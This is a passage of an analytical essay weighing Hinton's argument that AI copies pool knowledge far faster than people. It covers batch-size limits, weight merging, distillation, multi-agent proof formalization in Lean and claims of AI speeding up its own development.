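The gap is enormous whichever human figure we use. Some people hope to narrow it by using implanted electrodes to connect brains to computers or to each other. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that extra electrodes would help only up to a point. An implant can record a lot of brain activity, but the person still has to form a thought and decide to express it, and those steps may not get much faster. Skills are even harder to transfer. Copying a pattern of activity from one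 pianist's brain to another's would work only if the pattern also fitted the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. If Jiang is right, better technology will not give people anything like weight sharing.

### What each exchange loses

An exchange is lossless if the receiver can reconstruct exactly what the sender had. Copying a file of weights is lossless because the copy has every digit of every weight, and it will behave just as the original does if it runs in the same way. People have no comparable way to share what they have learned, and this part of Hinton's argument is very hard to dispute.

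Averaging loses information. In the example with two copies, the average change of 0.275 could have come from 0.40 and 0.15, or from 0.30 and 0.25, and the average alone doesn't show which. Each copy also loses some of what it would have learned on its own. If copy A had applied only its own change, its weight would have risen to 0.9 and its squared error would have fallen to 1.44 instead of 2.10. If one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it by the same amount, the weight doesn't change.

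Copy A's example needs a weight of 1.5 and copy B's needs a weight of 2, so no single weight can fit both. If the two copies repeat the procedure many times, they settle on 1.6, where both outputs are slightly wrong. A single network trained on both examples would also settle on 1.6. Averaging at every step therefore loses nothing compared with a single learner that has all the data, but each copy fits its own example less well than if it had trained alone. A larger network has more room to learn both examples without a compromise.

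Text loses much more. To choose each token, a language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers and then a probability for each of perhaps 32,000 tokens. The reader receives only the chosen token, which can carry at most 15 bits, because 2^15 is about 32,000. Two AI agents exchanging messages are therefore in much the same position as two people talking, or as the conversing machines Turing imagined. They can read and write far faster than people, but neither can reconstruct the other's weights from what it reads.

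### Bits sent and knowledge gained

Hinton's figures measure how many bits the copies send, which can be very different from how much they learn. Suppose one copy processes a page of 500 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the page contains about 2,500 bits. The copy then sends a trillion bits of weight changes. But all the other copies have the same weights, so any of them could have calculated the same changes from the page. The trillion bits therefore contain no more information than the page did, and sending the page would have used much less bandwidth.

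The other copies don't have to process the page themselves, which can save a lot of time. If one copy could process 10,000 tokens a second, it would take 63 years to get through a training text of 20 trillion tokens. A thousand copies splitting the text could do it in about 23 days. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár has questioned how far such gains in reading speed make learning faster.

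A short message can also convey something that is hard to learn. In the example of the lamp with thirty switches, a neural network would probably fail to work out which switches matter. A person who knew the answer could convey it in thirty bits, one for each switch, which is less than a third of the information in one of Hinton's sentences.

Jiang similarly argues that a few words can convey a great deal in conversation because the speakers already share a language, a history and a situation, so they only have to say what has changed. "The bridge is closed" might lead a driver to change the whole day's plans. The number of bits in the sentence measures how surprising it was, not how much the driver could infer from it.

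Conversely, a brain can receive a vast number of bits and learn little from them. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which a typist uses about ten. They also discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if the brains adapted perfectly, they learned only about two bits (log₂(180/40)) about the edges' angles.

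So the factor of ten billion is a poor measure of how much faster machines learn. A better comparison is how much text a person and a machine can each take in. Someone who read for eight hours a day for sixty years, at 30 bits per second, would take in about 19 billion bits. A training text of 20 trillion tokens, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, contains about 80 trillion bits, more than 4,000 times as much. This fits Hinton's statement that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, although much of the training text is repetitive and people learn a great deal without reading.

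## How much pooling speeds up learning

The sharing claim depends more on how much sooner a network becomes competent when more copies work on it than on how many bits the copies exchange. Engineers have measured this speedup carefully because they have to pay for the copies.

### When more copies stop helping

The gradient from a single example is an unreliable guide to reducing the error on all the data. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1, but the gradients from individual examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. One example will often push the weight the wrong way. The average of 100 examples is typically off by 10/√100 = 1, as large as the gradient itself. The average of 10,000 is typically off by only 0.1, so adding more examples hardly improves the change to the weight.

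McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this means for training time. A batch is the set of examples that all the copies together process before each change to the weights. If B is the number of examples in a batch, the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance is

S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B),

and the total number of examples needed is

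E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit).

S_min is the fewest steps that would be enough with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that would be enough with tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
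| 100 times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Well below the critical size, doubling the number of copies nearly halves the training time. Using ten times the critical amount of data per step makes training only about 1.8 times faster than at the critical size, and it takes 5.5 times as much data in total. No number of copies could make training more than twice as fast as at the critical size.

How much this limits pooling depends on the critical size. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for a system that plays the team video game *Dota 2*. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size for language models by branching off from partly trained networks and trying larger batches. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off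 at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). If each copy processed 16,000 tokens per step, about a thousand copies could work together efficiently. Merrill and colleagues also trained a model in 43 per cent fewer steps, with no loss of quality, by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rose.

So Hinton is right that thousands of copies can usefully pool what they learn, at least once training is under way. But the critical size grows more slowly than the data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that it depends mainly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the network. *Power Lines* (2025) confirmed this with a different method, and in both studies the critical size grew roughly as the square root of the amount of text. With a hundred times as much text,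 about ten times as many copies can therefore work efficiently, and training takes about ten times as many steps, one after another.

The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the newer optimizer Muon keeps benefiting from larger batches at sizes where AdamW, the usual choice, becomes unstable or stops gaining. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a run on 10.4 billion tokens in which batches of 2 million tokens did almost no harm, although the formula Zhang and colleagues fitted would put the critical size at about 1.2 million. The scatter of the gradients is also an imprecise guide. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats it as a useful intuition about where the gains shrink, and Merrill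 and colleagues found that it underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. From 64 to 1,024 problems per step, the model learned about as much from each attempt, so using 16 times as many problems per step cut the number of steps to about a sixteenth. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems per step, this no longer held. Even within the efficient range, they had to raise the learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the model. When they doubled the number of problems per step without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more attempts to reach the same score.

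### One subject or a thousand

All these measurements concern how soon a network reaches one goal. Hinton's thousand students each take a different course, so pooling should help them more. In the best case, each course changes its own set of weights, so the courses don't interfere. The copies can then add up their changes instead of averaging them, and each copy learns every course as well as the copy that took it. If a course takes 10,000 steps, one learner would need 10 million steps to take all thousand courses, while a thousand copies working in parallel would need 10,000 steps each. If all the copies took the same course, most of their work would be redundant once they passed the critical size.

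Real subjects lie in between. Law and history share a language, but a change that helps with one may help or harm the other. McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical size to be larger for more complex tasks, because the examples have less in common, and their results broadly fit this. Pooling therefore helps most with breadth, which is also where chatbots most obviously exceed any one person.

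### Copies that train apart

Copies that average their gradients at every step stay identical, but this requires very fast connections between them. If they train separately for a while, their weights drift apart, and averaging the weights can then destroy what the copies have learned.

A tiny network with two inner units shows how this works. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of what the two units pass on.

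| | First unit's weight | Second unit's weight | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have learned to remove a minus sign, but their units have taken on opposite roles, so their average outputs 0 for every input. Copies that start from the same trained network are much less likely to end up with swapped roles, though their changes can still conflict.

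In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when separately trained networks are merged. They trained eight copies of an image-recognition network, each on a different task, such as reading road signs or classifying satellite pictures. The copies averaged 90.5 per cent on their own tasks. A single network with the plain average of their weights scored 65.8 per cent across the eight tasks. A better method, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall before averaging, raised this to 73.6 per cent. One network trained on all eight tasks together scored 88.9 per cent. Merging did less damage in a larger network, where the better method reached 86 per cent. These results suggest that copies do better to share what they learn throughout training than to merge only at the end.

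Federated learning, which Bengio cites as an example of pooling, has the same problem when the devices hold different kinds of data. Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, divided a set of pictures unevenly among 100 simulated devices. Two leading methods kept only 10.1 and 34.5 per cent of the accuracy they had when the data were evenly mixed, while their own method kept 95.9 per cent. It did this by freezing most of the network and training only a simple final stage, so each device could learn much less from its data. That is enough to sort pictures into categories, but a machine that has to learn quite new abilities would probably need to change more of its weights.

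Pooling works better when copies work on similar data and average fairly often. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each copy takes perhaps 30 steps alone before they all combine their changes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared it with averaging at every step, using the same total amount of text. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher for a network of 35 million weights but only 1.1 per cent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger network did very slightly better than with ordinary training. However, a single copy with DiLoCo's extra correction every 30 steps did better still, so the improvement came from the correction, not from pooling.

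Using more copies makes the problem worse. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, divided a fixed amount of text among up to 96 copies of a network with 512 million weights. With the optimizer AdamW, the error with 96 copies was 0.31, or 12 per cent, higher than with ordinary training. By comparison, Hoffmann's formula predicts that going from 1 billion to 10 billion weights, with a hundred times as much computation, lowers the error by 0.45. With another optimizer, SPlus, the error with 96 copies rose by only 2.1 per cent.

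Much of the damage appeared even when the copies averaged after every step, before they had time to drift. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Suppose copy A has a gradient of 4 and a running estimate of about 4, while copy B has a gradient of −1 and an estimate of about 1. After the division, the two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the weight doesn't change. If the copies had averaged their gradients first, they would have got 1.5 and changed the weight. The damage therefore depends partly on how the copies process their gradients before sharing them, which engineers can improve.

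Pooling computation across distant data centres is already practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a network of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In real training runs, the resulting models averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for models trained the ordinary way.

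### Huszár's objection

Even perfect pooling only multiplies what each copy learns, and Ferenc Huszár objected in 2023 that each copy may learn very little. His example is a rule of word order, which a person can learn from one sentence. If a machine needs thousands of sentences to learn the same rule, reading thousands at once only makes up for how little it learns from each.

Suppose a person learns as much from one example as a machine does from 10,000. A thousand copies of the machine that pool perfectly would still learn only a tenth as fast as the person, if each copy gets examples at the same rate as the person. The copies learn much faster than the person when the examples are text that already exists, because they can read it so quickly, but they may learn more slowly when each example is a surgical operation or a season's harvest.

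Machines seem to need far more language than people. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, whereas a model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a large model also learns medicine, law and dozens of languages. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting training data to at most 100 million words. The best early entries scored within a few points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so a network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

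However, the first winner went through its text hundreds of times, which no child does. In the 2024 contest, the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to do better. More computation can apparently make up for some of the missing data. That weakens Huszár's objection when data are scarce and computers are cheap, though grammar is only a small part of what a child learns from those words.

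### Being told, and remembering it

Huszár's example also combines two abilities that are quite separate in current models. A model can learn a new rule from one sentence typed into the conversation and follow it immediately, but only while that sentence stays in its context, the text it is currently processing. Its weights don't change, so other copies don't learn the rule.

Models can learn a lot from their context. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. This supports Huszár's point about rules, at least for the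 models of that time. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more recent evidence against it, because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights.

Getting a lesson into the weights is much harder. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies and found that the networks stored only about half as much when they saw each fact 100 times as when they saw it 1,000 times. What networks store can also be inflexible. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that reverse the order. For example, a model trained on a composer's name followed by the title of her work may recognise her name but fail to say who wrote the work. The same model can answer easily when the sentence is in its context. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in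 2025 that models usually generalise more flexibly from text in their context than from the same text in training.

One remedy is to have a model read a passage, write out what follows from it, and then train on those notes. Adam Zweiger and colleagues tried this in 2025, testing a model with questions about passages it could no longer see. It scored 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone, and 47 per cent after training on notes it had learned to write. Hinton similarly thinks, Fortune (2026) reports, that a model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them, and then use the inconsistency to correct itself without new data. If this works well, a copy could learn much more from each experience, which would answer Huszár more directly than adding copies would.

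Zweiger's model also forgot earlier passages as it trained on later ones. The two examples from the last section show why. A weight of 1.5 fits copy A's example, and a weight of 2 fits copy B's. A single learner that trained on A's example until it was perfect, and then on B's, would end with a weight of 2 and answer 4 instead of 3 on A's example. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing the subjects. A machine that learned continually from its work would meet subjects in whatever order they came up, and would have to protect or revisit what it already knew. Pooling could help, because a thousand copies doing different jobs would provide a mixture at every step.

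### What the exchanged bits leave behind

Copies send far more bits during training than the network ends up storing. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured storage by training networks on random strings, which contain no pattern, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The networks stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated about 2 bits per weight for facts.

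At 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights can hold 3.6 trillion bits. The formula of Zhang and colleagues, extrapolated far beyond their experiments, gives a critical batch of about 41 million tokens for a training text of 20 trillion tokens. Training would then take about half a million steps. If each copy sends a 16-bit number for every weight at every step, it sends 8 × 10^18 bits in all, more than two million times what the network can hold. This is probably why DiLoCo can cut communication so much with so little harm.

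In reinforcement learning, the mismatch is even larger. An AI agent that works on a programming task for an hour and learns only whether it passed or failed gets at most one bit from the score. If it passes 1 per cent of the time, it gets 0.08 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain beforehand. A thousand copies working for an hour each would together get at most 1,000 bits from their scores, as much as ten of Hinton's sentences, though they might exchange trillions of bits to share that information. Pooling is still very useful here, because a learner needs a great many attempts when each reveals so little, and copies can make them at the same time.

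An agent can learn more from an attempt if it considers what happened as well as the score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of an agent repairing a program after an update removed a function it relied on. The agent replaces the function everywhere, and one test passes but others fail. It then undoes the change, makes a small local repair, and runs all the tests again. The lesson, to repair locally and run every test, fits in a sentence. Another agent can receive it through training, as a stored note or tool, or as a built-in step in the software around the model. A stored note takes few bits and works for a model of any design, but each agent has to find it and apply it correctly when it is needed. People share knowledge in much the same way, but a machine can send the note to a million others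 at once.

### Students that don't match their teachers

Distillation lets networks with different weights share knowledge, but the student often learns something different from what the teacher knew. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested this with students of the same design as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible. On handwritten digits, a small student gave the same answer as its teacher more than 99 per cent of the time. On new pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection covering 100 categories, a larger student agreed with its teacher less than 80 per cent of the time, even with extra training examples.

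The students had enough capacity, and more data helped only a little. The main obstacle was the training itself, since the students often failed to match the teacher even on the pictures they had trained on. In one experiment, the researchers started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still settled on a different solution, but one that started three eighths of the way learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. So a student may need a good part of its teacher's weights before it can learn to imitate the teacher exactly, and a network that has those weights could usually copy the rest.

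A poor match between student and teacher isn't always a failure, since some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the two disagree. Competence matters more than exact imitation for the sharing claim, and distillation often passes on competence well. But these were small image networks, and a student with the same overall score as its teacher may still lack something specific the teacher knew, a risk that copying the weights avoids.

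### Sending thoughts instead of words

Two models can also exchange the numbers they calculate internally, without putting them into words. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, its internal state holds about 65,000 bits per token, over 4,000 times the 15 bits that a token of text can carry. In 2025 Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li let one model pass its internal activity to another partway through a calculation. This improved results by up to 27 per cent over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation. The same year, Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's stored attention data into a form that another model could use. The two models were about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than when they exchanged text, and about twice as fast.

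These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 4,000. Most of the extra bits presumably don't matter for the answer, or the receiving model could have worked them out from the question. The exchange also leaves the receiving model's weights unchanged, so it helps with later problems only if the model saves the result or trains on it.

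## Whether pooled learning outpaces people in practice

Machines can exchange knowledge far faster than people can, but the sharing claim also requires machines' knowledge to grow faster than people's. The best evidence that it can comes from two 2026 projects in which teams of AI agents translated very long mathematical proofs into the proof-checking language Lean.

### Two proofs in five weeks

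Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to write the proof in Lean, and mathematicians expected the project to take years. In August 2026 dozens of agents running an Anthropic research model wrote a Lean proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, that proof has 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

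The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to a shared platform. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how it works:

1. An agent posts a statement that needs a proof.
2. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent posts several smaller statements and proves that together they imply the larger one.
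3. Any agent can pick an unproved statement and submit a proof, which Lean checks.
4. Every agent can then use the result and search for it by a description in ordinary language.

The platform keeps statements separate from their proofs, so an agent can build on a result while another agent is still proving it.

People gave the agents a one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice on priorities, but wrote no mathematics for them. The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* acknowledges that they followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two existing projects.

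The second project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated it into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. People did more here than in the Fermat project. Axiom's staff directed the agents throughout, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and include the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

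Teams of agents clearly outpace people at this kind of work. An earlier team of 15 people needed six years to formalise just one theorem in the classification. But both projects mainly translated mathematics people had already found. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, only about what formalisation can now do. Axiom's project added somewhat more, exposing 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and producing a new result in group theory.

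Neither project is evidence for averaging weights. The agents exchanged statements, proofs and notes, and Anthropic's accounts describe no training along the way, so the weights presumably stayed the same. Averaging had helped to train the model beforehand. During the project, the copies pooled their work much as mathematicians do, by publishing results for others to use, but they worked much faster and software checked the proofs. The new knowledge ended up in the library of proofs, where a fresh copy of the model would have to look it up.

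### A thousand agents

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One agent led and 999 helped. They used a database to claim tasks and share notes, and submitted finished proofs to a shared code repository. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they took 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team.

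The extra agents probably account for only part of that gain. The new team needed a third as many output tokens as the first team, perhaps because it had a newer model and a head start, including 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had proved. So although the new team had at least ten times as many agents, it produced tokens only about three times as fast.

A team led by Tsinghua University made a cleaner comparison while formalising parts of the classification. Its system was 4.2 times as fast when it ran independent tasks in parallel as when it did not, the Chinese science reporter 韩 (2026) writes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Changes that might affect the whole project still had to be made one at a time.

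Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this limit. If n agents can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent. When they can share 95 per cent of the work, a thousand agents are about 20 times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster. Formalisation is unusually easy to share, because a proof of one lemma doesn't depend on how another agent proves the next.

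Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The agents worked well together while they had many separate tests to pass. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, a single giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

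### When teams do worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget. This is how the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team differed from a single agent's on five of the six sets:

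| Tasks | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because they could look into different sources at once. In the video game *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

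The study shows that dividing a fixed computing budget among agents can worsen results. This doesn't quite contradict the sharing claim, because its supporters expect more copies to bring more computing power. The models were also much weaker than today's, with the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a stronger model won't make a sequence of dependent steps easier to share, and teams tended to help less where a single agent already did well.

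In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which the researchers call the efficient size. That label seems too strong, because an extra agent that does almost nothing also lowers the average, and total tokens kept rising as teams grew. To find the best size, one would have to measure how good the applications were and how soon each team finished them.

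### Copies of the same mistake

Identical copies may make identical mistakes, in which case asking more of them adds little. Suppose that n copies estimate a quantity, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

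Even different models share many errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of one model presumably make the same mistakes even more often.

The copies don't always agree, though, because each has seen different material and chance affects what it writes. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument about modular functions, and the second checked the point and dropped its approach.

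Lean checks proofs without a model's blind spots, but it can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of the statements that AI had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. On their platform, people therefore approve a project's main statements. To help them, a separate agent that hasn't seen the original translates each statement from Lean back into ordinary mathematics. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so a shared mistake in those fields could spread to every copy before anyone noticed.

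Kim and colleagues report that teams without central checking amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centrally coordinated teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### What copies have to wait for

A 2026 report by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and others at Google DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI*, argues that enough copies of a human-level AI would add up to superintelligence even if no single copy exceeded human ability. In one of its projections, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 summarises in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), 1,000 copies multiply tenfold each year and number 100 million after five years. They would then outnumber the world's roughly nine million researchers, and they might also think faster.

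Whether knowledge would grow in proportion depends partly on how long experiments take. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however many copies plan it. More copies can sometimes save time by running experiments side by side. To find the lowest of 1,000 doses that has an effect, a researcher can test the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, which takes ten rounds. Testing all 1,000 at once takes one round but about a hundred times as many experiments, so it needs far more laboratory space and materials. Good predictions can also replace some experiments, as AlphaFold's do, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had already measured.

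Copies also can't share a fact that none of them has observed. If nobody has written down which valve in a particular factory sticks on cold mornings, no copy can learn it by reading. Once one copy finds out, it can share the fact with all the others almost immediately. The sharing claim looks strongest here, because a million copies working in a million places would come across many such facts. They would still need access to those places and permission to pass on what they learned.

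Running the copies costs much more than copying the weights. The first Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $300,000 at $50 per million, the list price that *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives for the comparable model Fable 5.1. At the newer model's price of $40 per million, the 1,000-agent run would cost about $80,000. Neither figure includes the cost of processing the text the agents read. Both runs are cheap compared with years of specialists' time, but the cost would limit how many copies anyone ran on a problem of doubtful value.

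### How people pool what they learn

Hinton compares a person speaking a sentence with copies of a model exchanging a trillion bits. But people also pool knowledge through writing, schools and the division of labour. A book takes no more effort to write for a million readers than for one, and people can keep learning from it after its author dies. At school, a child can learn in a few years what mathematicians took centuries to work out.

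Because of the division of labour, most people never need to learn most of the knowledge they use. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, describe the classification of finite simple groups as a collaboration across generations and countries in which trust and consensus played a part. A mathematician can apply the finished theorem after reading a few lines, without studying the 15,000 pages of proof. A team of copies should therefore be compared with a whole scientific community and its libraries rather than with one person.

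Such communities do lose knowledge when people die, as Hinton's argument emphasises. Scientific American reported in 2015 that ageing mathematicians were trying to preserve the proof of the classification, which was scattered over hundreds of articles, before the people who understood it died. Four of them had written a 350-page overview. People also share mistakes. One important gap in the proof went unfilled for more than twenty years, and mathematicians had missed many of the problems that Axiom's agents found.

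Slow exchange can even be an advantage. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of people to invent a remedy in a computer game. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's work, while others had only partial contact. Members of the fully connected groups soon copied whoever was most successful, and their approaches became less varied. The partly connected groups kept several approaches going and sometimes combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group reached. Copies that average their weights at every step are as fully connected as possible. Engineers could keep some groups of copies apart to preserve variety, but they would give up some of the speed that Hinton's argument relies on.

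### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so if machine learning can speed up its own progress, the effect should appear early at these companies. Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts. In one, described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

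The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google had released four of them in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs without people.

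Both accounts could be true. If the easy improvements are running out, AI might be contributing a great deal by keeping progress at its old rate. Frequent releases don't show that ability is growing faster, since a company can release several versions of one generation quickly. The index, which shows steady progress, is better evidence of the rate than the releases or Kavukcuoglu's general statement, though it may have missed a very recent change.

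The amount of code AI writes doesn't show whether pooled learning outpaces people. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that by September AI had made 91.3 per cent of the lab's code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code had needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Amdahl's law also limits how much faster coding can speed up research, because other steps, such as large training runs, still take months. If coding took 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI made it ten times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.6 times as fast.

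An experiment could show which account is right. A lab could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with equal staff and computing budgets, and let some teams use its newest models while others used only models from a year earlier. After six months it would measure how much less computation each team's methods needed to reach a fixed score on private tests. If the teams with the newest models had cut the computation to a quarter and the others had cut it to a half, the newer models would have doubled the rate of progress, because cutting to a quarter means halving twice. To test pooling itself, a third group could use the newest models and the same number of agents, but prevent the agents from seeing one another's results.
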